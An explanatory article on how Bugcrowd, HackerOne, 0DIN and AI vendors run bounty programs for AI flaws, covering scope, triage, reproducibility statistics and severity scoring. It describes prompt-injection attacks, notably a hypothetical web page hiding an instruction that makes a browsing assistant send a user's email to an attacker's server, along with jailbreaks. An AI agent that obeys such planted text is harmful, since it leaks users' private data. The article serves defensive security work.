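# Crowdsourced vulnerability disclosure platforms and the testing of AI systems

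## What is a crowdsourced vulnerability disclosure platform, and how did it come to test AI?

A crowdsourced vulnerability disclosure platform is a company that runs flaw-reporting programs for other organisations. It supplies outside testers, a website where they file reports, and usually staff who read each report first. The two best known, Bugcrowd and HackerOne, both started in 2012 and built their businesses on ordinary software such as websites, phone apps and payment systems. HackerOne says it manages more than 1,950 bounty programs and that testers earned $81 million through it in twelve months (Red Hot Cyber, *100 bug researchers, $32 million! HackerOne*, 2025). Since 2023 both companies have also sold testing of AI systems, mostly large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text) and the products other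 firms build on them.

### The problem the platforms solve

People outside a company regularly find flaws in its products. For example, a student might notice that changing one digit in a shop's web address opens another customer's invoice. She may not know whom to tell, whether the shop will thank or sue her, or whether the discovery is worth any money. The shop receives emails from strangers, some mistaken and a few close to blackmail, and has to work out which ones matter. Both sides need a channel for reports, a set of rules, a price and somebody to judge the claim.

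The simplest arrangement is a vulnerability disclosure program, a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with no promise of payment. The shop has one if it publishes an address for security reports and says how it will treat people who send them. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. The student might receive $500 for reporting the invoice leak. Each program has a scope, which lists the products and kinds of failure it accepts or excludes. The shop might accept reports about its checkout but refuse any about its delivery partner's website. Some programs are private and admit only testers whom the organisation invites or whose applications it accepts. A bank, for example, might ask twenty specialists in mobile payments to examine an unreleased app. Triage is the review that checks whether a report is genuine, new and in scope, and assesses how severe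 the flaw is. A reviewer who receives a second report of the invoice leak will close it as a duplicate.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. People also have trouble finding the channels that exist. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI failures and consulted 49 experts. They concluded that even experienced AI researchers struggle to tell where a report should go, and that many people post their findings on social media instead.

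### Who gives what, and who gets paid

The customer is the organisation whose product is being tested. It provides the money, sets the scope and usually offers testers some legal protection. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers safe harbor on its Bugcrowd page, which means it promises not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules. In return, the customer gets many more people looking for vulnerabilities. *Bug bounty platforms*, a study of 24 platforms by Standoff 365, which runs one itself, contrasts the five to fifteen employees a security firm might assign to an application for about a month with the hundreds or thousands of registered testers who could examine it for years. However, platforms have good reason to count registered testers rather than active ones. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* provides a more useful measure. Using public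 data from 2018 and 2019, it found that the average program on HackerOne cost about $84,000 a year and could expect 156 valid reports.

Testers risk working for nothing, because a bounty pays only for results and the second person to report a flaw normally earns nothing. They also agree to keep their findings confidential for a time. OpenAI, for example, requires them to wait until its security team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. In return, testers get money, permission to attack a system they would otherwise have no right to touch, and a public track record. Walshe and Simpson observed that many people file reports without any promise of payment, because a good reputation on the site brings invitations to private programs.

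The platform helps the customer write the scope and the price list, advertises the program to its testers, and checks each report before the customer has to deal with it. Standoff 365 found three charges for these services: a placement fee that varies by customer, an annual subscription averaging $16,000, and a commission averaging 20% on top of every reward. At that rate, a $1,000 bounty costs the customer $1,200. Terms differ a good deal between companies and over time. Walshe and Simpson recorded a surcharge of only 5% for organisations that used HackerOne's free hosting, with the company earning its money from support and from running programs outright. Bugcrowd (2026) now also earns income from AI developers by selling them collections of real, vulnerable open-source software on which a model can practise finding and fixing bugs. It says that no customer data or testers' work goes into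 these collections.

The platform may judge a report valid, but the customer sets the reward, and OpenAI's rules let the company change a finding's priority and reward at its sole discretion. A tester who disagrees can appeal to the platform, but the platform has a conflict of interest because the customer pays it a subscription.

### What counts as a flaw in an AI system

AI products contain plenty of ordinary bugs, which are mistakes in code, but they also fail in ways that don't come from coding mistakes. Longpre and colleagues therefore define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications has a flaw in this sense even though nobody attacked it. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for customers, distinguishes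 AI security, which covers technical exploits such as extracting a chatbot's confidential instructions, from AI safety, which covers harmful or biased outputs, invented facts and content that the safeguards should have blocked.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse, for example a request for bomb-making instructions written as dialogue for a play. A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material an AI system reads, and that the system then follows as an instruction. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as browsing or sending messages on a user's behalf. An attacker might, for example, use white text on a white web page to hide an instruction for a browsing agent to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger.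 The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so prompt injection looks much more like a conventional security problem, and companies have found it easier to fit into a bounty program.

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws. For example, a bank might have ten people spend two weeks trying to make its chatbot reveal other customers' balances. Developers do much of this work with their own staff, but the platforms also sell it as an outside service.

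### OpenAI's launch in 2023, and what it left out

Companies were paying outsiders to find bugs before crowdsourced disclosure platforms existed. Netscape began doing so for its web browser in the mid-1990s. In 2002 the security firm iDefense opened a program that paid for flaws in any vendor's products, and TippingPoint followed in 2005 with its Zero Day Initiative. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, which recounts this history, says that HackerOne and Bugcrowd then let companies pay outsiders to report directly to them, without an intermediary that bought the information first.

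AI testing began on these platforms with little publicity. HackerOne says it started testing AI in January 2023, and in figures published by SecurityInformed it claimed more than 1,200 safety and security reports from over 200 testers since then. OpenAI (2023) drew headlines on 11 April 2023 when it opened a public bug bounty and hired Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards, which then ranged from $200 to $20,000.

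The program covered the systems around OpenAI's models but not the models themselves. According to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, OpenAI wanted help with systems including cloud resources, plugins and connections to other companies' services. The rules on Bugcrowd excluded issues that concerned only the content of prompts and responses. These included jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that models make with apparent confidence), and getting the model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things. Model behaviour qualified only if researchers could show that it had a direct, verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope. Other model issues went on a separate feedback form, and OpenAI did not pay for those reports.

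OpenAI's stated reason was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quoted this explanation on the day the program launched.

When an engineer fixes the shop's invoice leak by adding the missing permission check, the leak is gone, and any later report of it is a duplicate. With a jailbreak, the developer may block a request disguised as a play, but the same request disguised as a history lesson may still work, and nobody can say with confidence whether that is a second flaw or the first one again. The people triaging reports then can't reliably identify duplicates, and a company that pays per report could pay many times for one weakness that it cannot yet repair. HackerOne sells this kind of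 testing, and the manual for its red-teaming service, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, warns customers that many AI safety problems call for something broader than a code fix, such as retraining the model.

But the objection is more about how to write a bounty than whether to offer one. It assumes that companies are paying for bugs they can patch. Later programs had other uses for reports. For example, IBM opened a HackerOne program for its Granite models with up to $100,000 in total rewards, and planned to use successful attacks to create more training data, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. A report used this way is worth paying for even if no engineer can fix the flaw it describes.

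OpenAI's security bug bounty attracted many participants, but they found little at first. The Record reported more than 4,500 sign-ups and, by mid-June 2023, 50 accepted vulnerabilities. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, called the early response "noisy", with many newcomers who were not yet finding critical flaws, and added that OpenAI was a young company with few systems exposed to the internet. The program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI raised its payouts again that November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

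### 0DIN and the return of the intermediary

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, created 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), a bounty program solely for generative AI, to fill the gap that such exclusions left. Mozilla complained that AI companies on the existing platforms either paid for defects in supporting software but not in the models, or ran temporary contests that benefited only their own models.

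On Bugcrowd and HackerOne, each customer runs its own program and pays for flaws in its own products, while 0DIN buys the flaws itself. One price list covers models from many companies, and 0DIN's *Program Scope* names systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others. The price list includes jailbreaks, which 0DIN describes as bypassing a model's guardrails to produce restricted content, and the extraction of a model's hidden instructions. For flaws in applications rather than models, 0DIN requires that the attack start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action.

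According to CyberMaterial, a security news site, 0DIN checks a report and may then offer to buy it, and if the tester accepts, 0DIN contacts the affected developer. iDefense and TippingPoint did much the same twenty years earlier. Testers can sell a flaw in a model even when its developer does not pay for flaws, but 0DIN does not control the product and can only pass the problem on. How 0DIN recovers the money is less well documented. CyberSecTools, a product directory and not a strong source, lists a scanner, an intelligence feed and detection tools that 0DIN builds from the flaws it has bought.

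### The forms of engagement sold for AI

An open bounty admits anyone, runs continuously and pays per finding. However, HackerOne began requiring identity checks before testers submit reports in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). HackerOne advises customers to write the scope of an AI bounty as plain statements of what the system must never do, such as reading data that belongs to other users. For safety failures, it recommends "flags", which are forbidden outcomes with fixed prices, such as $250 for an image containing blood. Testers may reach the same outcome by many routes, so pricing the outcome spares the customer from deciding whether each prompt is a new bug. This addresses part of OpenAI's 2023 objection. A disclosure program is equally open but unpaid, and Bugcrowd's *AI Safety & Security Solutions* markets it as a "neighborhood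 watch" for AI risk.

A private campaign admits only people whom the organisation has invited or accepted. It also pays per finding, though sometimes only the first full success earns the main prize. Most platforms offer both private and public programs, but Standoff 365 names two, Synack and Cobalt, that offer only private ones. AI developers also run private campaigns themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole range of forbidden requests. Entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This gave reviewers a yes-or-no test for an otherwise vague failure. OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent that July and kept it private; entrants must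 meet its eligibility criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts prompt injection against agents but leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns.

An AI penetration test is a short, private examination by a small team that the platform picks. Bugcrowd (2024) added one to its catalogue in May 2024. Bugcrowd selects the testers for their skills and track record, and the customer receives a final report and a retest of the repairs. Customers traditionally pay for such a test per engagement, which buys the testers' time regardless of what they find. HackerOne's AI red teaming is also a fixed project, but its testers earn a reward for each finding. After about a week of scoping and a workshop in which the customer names the outcomes it most fears, HackerOne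 chooses suitable testers from a pool that it puts at over a thousand AI specialists. The project then lasts 15 or 30 days and ends with a report that the customer can show to an auditor.

Bugcrowd also sells a bias assessment, a private engagement in which trusted testers look for ways an application treats groups of people unfairly. It pays per finding, and more for findings with greater demonstrated impact. A tester who thinks a loan adviser is prejudiced therefore has to show it, perhaps by submitting the same loan application under two names and getting different answers. An ordinary AI bounty program may well reject that report, since HackerOne's guide gives "bias without security impact" as an example of what a customer can declare out of scope.

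## What happens to a report about an AI system after it is submitted?

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI assistant that can browse the web and read its user's inbox, and it pays for reports of flaws in the assistant through a platform. A tester called Marta writes a web page about hiking boots and hides a prompt injection in it. The injection is a paragraph instructing the assistant to find the user's latest email and then open an address on Marta's server with the text of the email attached to the end. Anyone who asks the assistant to summarise the page gets a few sentences about boots, while Marta's server saves a copy of their email.

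### The brief and the submission

Marta begins with the program brief, in which the developer sets out the scope, testing rules and rewards. Some companies now write parts of the brief specifically for AI. Adobe says its updated policy describes the AI attack scenarios that interest it most and lists AI exclusions separately, so that testers know the boundaries before they start.

The brief also limits whom Marta may attack. OpenAI's safety bounty requires testers to use only their own test accounts as victims, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Marta does the same. She opens a second account with the assistant, fills its inbox with made-up emails and steals those.

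OpenAI also requires that a flaw be in the design or implementation of an active product and that a clear set of steps could fix it. According to ITPro, the company told testers that it cannot reward requests for general product improvements. A report titled "The assistant trusts web pages too much" would probably fail on that ground, while "The assistant opens addresses containing inbox text without asking the user" describes the same hijack and suggests a fix.

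Bugcrowd (2024) advises testers to include proof of exploitation where it might affect a report's priority. Marta therefore attaches the server log that shows the made-up email arriving, along with the full text of the page, her request to the assistant and the time of each attempt. She also states how many attempts she made and how many worked.

### Can the reviewer make it happen again?

On most programs, the platform's staff read the report first. OpenAI's own safety and security teams handle reports to its safety bounty, and may move a report between that program and the older security bounty. A hijack that leaks email could belong to either. Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* show that since August 2025 its customers have also been able to move a misfiled report to another program if the report is new or has just passed triage.

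In December 2025 Bugcrowd introduced an AI assistant that helps reviewers by summarising reports, explaining how an attack works and suggesting fixes. If the discussion stalls, Marta can formally request a response. The request expires after ten business days if nobody answers.

The reviewer still has to try the attack. A single visit is enough to confirm an ordinary bug, such as the shop's invoice leak. Marta's hijack is harder to confirm because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same page and the same request may produce a leak once and a harmless summary five minutes later. The developer may also have updated the model since Marta's test without telling her or the reviewer. If the reviewer's first attempt fails, they can't tell from that attempt alone whether the report is false, they were unlucky, or the model has changed.

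OpenAI deals with this by setting a minimum success rate. For a third-party prompt injection to qualify for its safety bounty, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement does not specify how many trials a tester must run, although the number matters a great deal.

Suppose Marta's page really works 40% of the time, which is below the threshold of half. If each attempt is independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. In ten attempts, the chance of exactly five successes is about 20%, of six 11%, and of seven or more about 5%. A hijack that should fail the rule will therefore appear to pass it about 37% of the time. With twenty attempts, that falls to about 24%. A page that really works 60% of the time will also sometimes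 fail the rule by succeeding in fewer than half of its attempts.

| Number of attempts | Chance that a 40% hijack passes | Chance that a 60% hijack fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

These figures assume that Marta runs one series and reports it honestly. If she runs three series of ten and submits only the best, a hijack that works 40% of the time has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least five times in one or more of them. A tester can get much the same result without cheating, by adjusting the page, trying again and stopping when the numbers look good.

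A program should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and ask for every result, including the failures. Each attempt should use the same page and start from a fresh conversation, because earlier messages can affect what the model does. The report should give the date and, if the product displays it, the model version. The reviewer should then run a separate series of attempts instead of relying on Marta's count.

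Clear cases need only ten attempts rather than a hundred. A reviewer could accept a report if the hijack succeeds eight or more times, reject it if the hijack succeeds two or fewer times, and run fifty more attempts if the count falls in between. A hijack with a 40% success rate has only about a 1% chance of succeeding eight or more times out of ten, and one with a 60% success rate has the same chance of succeeding two or fewer times.

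Even a well-measured success rate is a poor guide to danger. If ten thousand people ask the assistant about Marta's page and the hijack works 5% of the time, five hundred lose an email. The 50% rule would exclude that attack, even though it would be useful to a criminal. The rule mostly keeps reviewers from spending days on flukes, which is reasonable for a program with limited staff. A program that also seeks reports of rarer hijacks could set a lower minimum, require more attempts, and ask for the measured rate to help set the reward.

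### Is it a new flaw?

The reviewer next searches for earlier reports of the same flaw. Suppose another tester reported last week that a calendar invitation could make the assistant send out the user's contact list. Marta's attack reaches the assistant by a different route, uses different words and steals different data, but both attacks rely on the assistant opening an address that an attacker wrote. If the developer stops the assistant from doing that, neither attack will work, and the reviewer can fairly call Marta's report a duplicate. If the developer only filters calendar invitations, Marta's attack will still work, so her report describes a separate flaw. The reviewer may have to decide whether the report is a duplicate before anyone has chosen the repair.

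A platform's count of valid reports can include the same flaw many times. Bugcrowd, for example, counts duplicates as valid submissions in its tool for forecasting a program's results, and leaves them out only when it counts unique submissions.

### How severe is it?

Severity determines how quickly the developer acts and usually how much it pays. Reviewers on Bugcrowd start from the company's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a public list of flaw types with a suggested priority for each. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* defines P1 flaws as critical, such as those that allow financial theft or give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. P2 flaws affect the security of the software and the processes it supports. P3 flaws affect multiple users and require little or no action from them to trigger. P4 flaws affect single users and require some user action or significant preparation to trigger.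 P5 covers behaviour that nobody can exploit or that the customer accepts as a business risk.

Bugcrowd says its engineers set these baselines by starting with the generally accepted industry view of each vulnerability type's impact. They then considered how often customers accepted each type of report, what priority it usually received and which types customers commonly excluded. The ratings therefore partly reflect what customers have been willing to pay for. Anyone can propose changes, and staff discuss them at a weekly meeting.

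The changelog of Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* records the first entries for large language models in December 2023, in version 1.12:

- Prompt injection received P1.
- Poor handling of a model's output, for example when a website runs code that the model has written without checking it, received P1.
- Training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the material a model learns from, received P1.
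- Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires, received P2.
- Prompts that consume excessive computing resources received "varies", which leaves the priority to the reviewer.

In July 2024 Bugcrowd added eight entries for bias to its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), all marked "varies". The taxonomy has since reached at least version 1.19.1. *VRT Update (1.19.1)* describes changes to the entries for server and network flaws and mentions none to those for AI. Other versions came out in between, though, so the 2023 ratings may have changed. The live list has the current ones.

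Her report would start at P1 under the 2023 entry because it describes a prompt injection. But the attack steals one person's email at a time, and only after that person asks about the page, which seems much closer to the general definition of P4. Bugcrowd calls its ratings a baseline because the facts of a case can differ this much from the starting rating, and it leaves the final priority to the customer.

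The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw by the circumstances of the attack instead of the name of the flaw. A reviewer answers set questions about how easy the attack is and what damage it does, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, owns CVSS, and the latest version is 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Since March 2026, Bugcrowd has been able to suggest CVSS answers automatically from its own taxonomy for customers who opt in.

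Version 3.1, which is still widely used, has a published formula that can be applied to Marta's case. Her attack comes over the internet, takes little effort and requires no account with the victim's organisation. It needs the victim to do something, and it exposes confidential data without altering anything. The score is 6.5, or Medium, if the reviewer treats the inbox and the assistant as one system. If the reviewer treats them as separate systems, the damage counts as spreading from one to the other, and the score rises to 7.4, or High. Both readings are defensible because AI agents are built to connect systems. The formula also has no direct measure of success rate. Reviewers can only rate attack complexity as low or high, so hijacks that work 50% and 95% of the time could get the same score.

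Some developers use their own severity tables. In November 2024, Microsoft's table for AI rated a prompt injection Critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user had to click at least once. If the injection only changed what the model wrote, Microsoft treated it as a content issue and assessed it separately under its responsible AI principles. Microsoft rated poisoned training data Critical if the model's decisions affected other people and Low if they affected only the attacker. Google (2023) similarly accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets.

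| System | What mainly sets the rating | Marta's hijack | The same page if it only altered the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, 2023 entry | Type of flaw, adjusted for context | P1 | P1, which a reviewer would probably lower |
| CVSS 3.1 | Ease of attack and damage done | 6.5 (Medium) | 4.3 (Medium) |
| Microsoft, 2024 table | Effect on another user, and whether that user must act | Important | Content issue, no security rating |

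Microsoft's approach fits this case best because it is based on what actually happened to another person, but it still leaves room for argument. Marta could say that asking an assistant to summarise a page is ordinary use and shouldn't count as a click, which would make her report Critical. If the developer later lets the assistant read pages on its own, her argument becomes much stronger, even though the flaw is the same.

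Scoring systems such as CVSS are much less useful when an AI system does harm without a security breach. Intigriti, another bounty platform, argues that CVSS remains the right tool for many AI security findings but that AI safety needs an approach specific to each customer. A racist answer would get the same CVSS score whether it came from a children's tutor or a tool for studying hate speech, but the harm would be quite different. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

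### Hand-over and reward

Once the reviewer accepts Marta's report, it goes to the developer's engineers. Bugcrowd can automatically create a task for it in Jira, a program many engineering teams use to track work, and since September 2025 it has also been able to copy the priority. The engineers can check things the reviewer usually can't, such as whether other products share the flaw or whether anyone has already used it on real customers. They may raise or lower the priority as a result.

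That decision affects Marta's income because a higher priority generally brings a higher reward, as Bugcrowd's *Our AI strategy for preemptive security* explains. The developer can still cancel the reward for a short time after issuing it. In January 2026, Bugcrowd introduced an eight-hour window for this, so that customers can correct errors before the payment becomes final.

### Did the fix work?

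One way the developer can repair the assistant is to restrict what it can do, for example by blocking any address that contains text from the inbox or by asking the user for permission first. This prevents this kind of attack regardless of what the hidden paragraph contains. But it makes the product more awkward to use, since people buy an assistant partly to avoid approving every step.

The other option is to make the system better at recognising hostile text. The developer might train a filter on Marta's page and others like it, or retrain the model to ignore such instructions. Users would notice little difference. However, as with jailbreaks, a filter that blocks one wording of an instruction may miss the same instruction in Portuguese.

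An ordinary retest repeats the original attack and checks that it fails. Bugcrowd's AI assistant can write retest scripts for Nuclei, a scanning tool that sends prepared requests and examines the responses. Running such a script once is usually enough to check a fix for the invoice leak, but would provide very little evidence that Marta's hijack had been fixed. If the repaired assistant still leaks one time in ten, ten attempts will all be clean about 35% of the time. It takes around 30 clean attempts to reduce that chance below 5%, and around 300 for a leak that happens one time in a hundred.

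Those numbers cover only one wording. A useful retest also needs versions of the attack that the developer did not use to train the filter, preferably written by someone who did not build the filter. Marta is an obvious candidate, since she knows how the attack works and has no reason to test the repair leniently. Even then, the retest can show only that the filter stopped the versions she tried.

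Model updates also make it harder to tell whether the filter worked. If the developer changed the model in the same week as it added the filter, the model change may have stopped the leak. The engineers can check by running Marta's page against the updated model with the filter switched off. A later update could also bring the leak back, so they should keep her page and its variants and run them again before each release. Bugcrowd lets a customer mark a report as resolved, and the invoice leak usually needs no more work after that. For a hijack blocked by a filter, "resolved" applies only to the version of the product tested on that date.

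The program's rules determine whether Marta may publish her findings, and the type of repair should affect when. Her page is of little use to anyone else if the developer has blocked the route, but if the developer has only trained a filter, attackers can use the page as a tested starting point for their next wording.

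## Which AI failures will companies pay outsiders to report?

Bounty programs that mention AI usually pay for failures that let an attacker reach someone else's data or account, or steal the model itself. They pay much less often for jailbreaks, and hardly ever for false statements. Marta's report had a good chance of earning money because her web page took another person's email. If the assistant had only told her, wrongly, that the boots were waterproof, few companies would have paid her for reporting it.

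### A study of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues identified 264 AI vendors, including the largest, by combining nine lists of AI products and removing duplicate companies. The market research firm Gartner publishes these lists for businesses to consult before they buy, and they cover chat applications, coding assistants, model providers and data science platforms, among others. The researchers left out companies that only install someone else's chatbot on a website, so the results may not apply to the many small firms that use AI in that way.

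They then searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr (a bounty platform for AI software), in the security contact files that some websites publish, on search engines and on the vendor's own site. They found nothing at 96 vendors, the 36% without a reporting channel. Another 40% ran a bounty and 16% ran an unpaid disclosure program. The remaining 21 vendors offered little more than an email address.

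Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what these vendors had written into 422 short passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers separately sorted the same 100 passages and scored 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A score that high suggests the results don't depend much on who did the sorting.

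The policies named specific AI flaws 140 times. The table gives the counts for eight common ones. The shares are calculated from these counts because the paper's percentages vary slightly between passages (hallucination is 17% in one and 14% in another).

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
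| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares are based on small numbers. If one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks started accepting them, the share in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. The shares also cover only companies that raised the subject, and the three that accept jailbreaks make up about 1% of the whole sample. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for the small counts to explain. Policies accepted data access and unauthorised actions 17 times out of 17, and jailbreaks and hallucinations 4 times out of 18.

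The 45% figure for harmful or insecure output combines two different problems. Harmful output might be a racist joke, while insecure output, such as code that a website runs without checking it, is an ordinary security bug produced by an AI model. The figure therefore probably overstates how many companies would pay for reports of harmful output alone.

Companies are most willing to pay when their policy specifies the damage but not the method. For example, a shop that pays for reports of any leak of customer orders doesn't need to decide whether AI is a special case. It pays whether the attacker typed database commands into a search box or persuaded the shop's chatbot to reveal the orders. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that many AI flaws fit into existing bounty rules.

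Of the 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine paid more than they did for most bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional bug.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

The study sorts the 264 vendors into three profiles. It calls 46 of them proactive because they tell testers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain their rules in detail and encourage reports. Skyscanner, a travel search company, supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight direct AI reports to a separate form or address and pay nothing for them.

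The 115 silent vendors have a reporting channel but do not mention AI in their policies. They may still fix AI flaws that testers report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. Of the silent vendors, 49 host their policy on a platform whose submission form includes AI categories, so a tester can select "prompt injection" from a menu without knowing whether the company will consider the report.

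The last profile, restrictive, covers 103 vendors, or 39%, but the name is misleading. It includes all 96 vendors with no reporting channel, and a start-up that has never published a security address probably hasn't taken a position on AI flaws. Only seven vendors refuse reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse make 53, while the paper reports elsewhere that 48 mention AI flaws.

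### Are the reasons for exclusion good ones?

Eight vendors excluded AI reports that did not demonstrate impact. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* applies this standard to jailbreaks, which typically affect only the session of the person who writes them. That reasoning is convincing when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much less so when the answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because the people at risk are outside the conversation.

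A better test is whether the model gives the user something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in force in early 2025, excluded harmful answers that were already available online, and OpenAI now makes a similar exception for information that is easy to find with a search engine. A recipe copied from a public chemistry forum would earn nothing under this test, while a correct answer to a question that stumps most chemists could earn a large reward. The test is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the answer, and few triage teams include a chemist.

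Seven vendors excluded behaviour that they expect from their products. A company may expect behaviour because it designed the product that way, as when a story-writing app describes a gruesome murder on request, or only because it knows about a fault, as when a travel assistant often invents flights. It can reasonably refuse to pay for reports of routine hallucinations like these, because it already knows about the problem and customers will report new examples for free. But this is a poor reason to exclude a hallucination that nobody knew about and that does serious damage.

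The study takes its title from Google's remark that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", and cites it as a reason vendors give for excluding harmful content. In Google's rules, however, the remark introduces a program that pays for reports of abuse risks. Google does exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations from the program, saying it has another channel for them. Its example of an abuse risk is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a huge database of users. Google would keep the useful feature despite its inherent risk, and pay for a report that the limit was missing.

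Five vendors cited the difficulty of reproducing failures. Google says its staff sometimes can't reproduce a failure even from a well-written report with a clear video. This takes up reviewers' time, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence, as OpenAI does by setting a minimum success rate for hijacks. It also doesn't explain why companies accept prompt injections much more often than jailbreaks, since both depend on a model whose output varies.

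Two vendors said that they could not fix some AI flaws directly, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for not paying for reports of them in 2023. Google also has trouble telling whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and suspects that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Companies do pay for reports of prompt injections, although these raise much the same problems when the only defence is a filter.

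The objection is also much weaker if the company pays for defeating a particular safeguard instead of for each prompt. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) takes this approach and lists continuous assessment of the company's safeguards among its aims. If a tester gets past the safeguard, Anthropic learns that it is weaker than it looked, which is useful to know before releasing a more capable model, even if the repair takes months.

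Lack of impact is the best of these reasons because it is about harm, while the others are mostly about the cost of running a program.

### The harms that most programs leave out

A company that pays only for damage to data, accounts and models will miss many of the failures that the public complains about. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that draws heavily on press reports. Of the 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, 320 involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these 320 and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misread them. Each of these two problems accounted for less than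 10% of incidents.

The researchers also examined 260 papers on attacks against AI from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Academics had much the same interests as companies. More than half of the papers dealt with adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction. This is partly due to the choice of security conferences, and a sample from conferences on fairness would have looked different.

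Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injections, which spread on social media after the release of ChatGPT.

The comparison with incidents is rough. Journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that insults a celebrity than a data leak that a company repairs quietly, so the database probably exaggerates the share of harmful content. A company may also deal with such content through its own testing, which a study of published policies would miss. But press coverage alone probably doesn't explain a gap between 41% and 5%.

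Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Most programs would reject a report of this because nobody attacked the chatbot and no data leaked. The pharmacy could cover such failures by listing fifty common medicines and paying $1,000 to anyone who shows that the chatbot recommends more than the maximum dose of one of them in at least five of ten fresh conversations. A reviewer could check that claim in a few minutes with the leaflet from the packet. The rule would still be based on an outcome, though one that security teams don't usually list.

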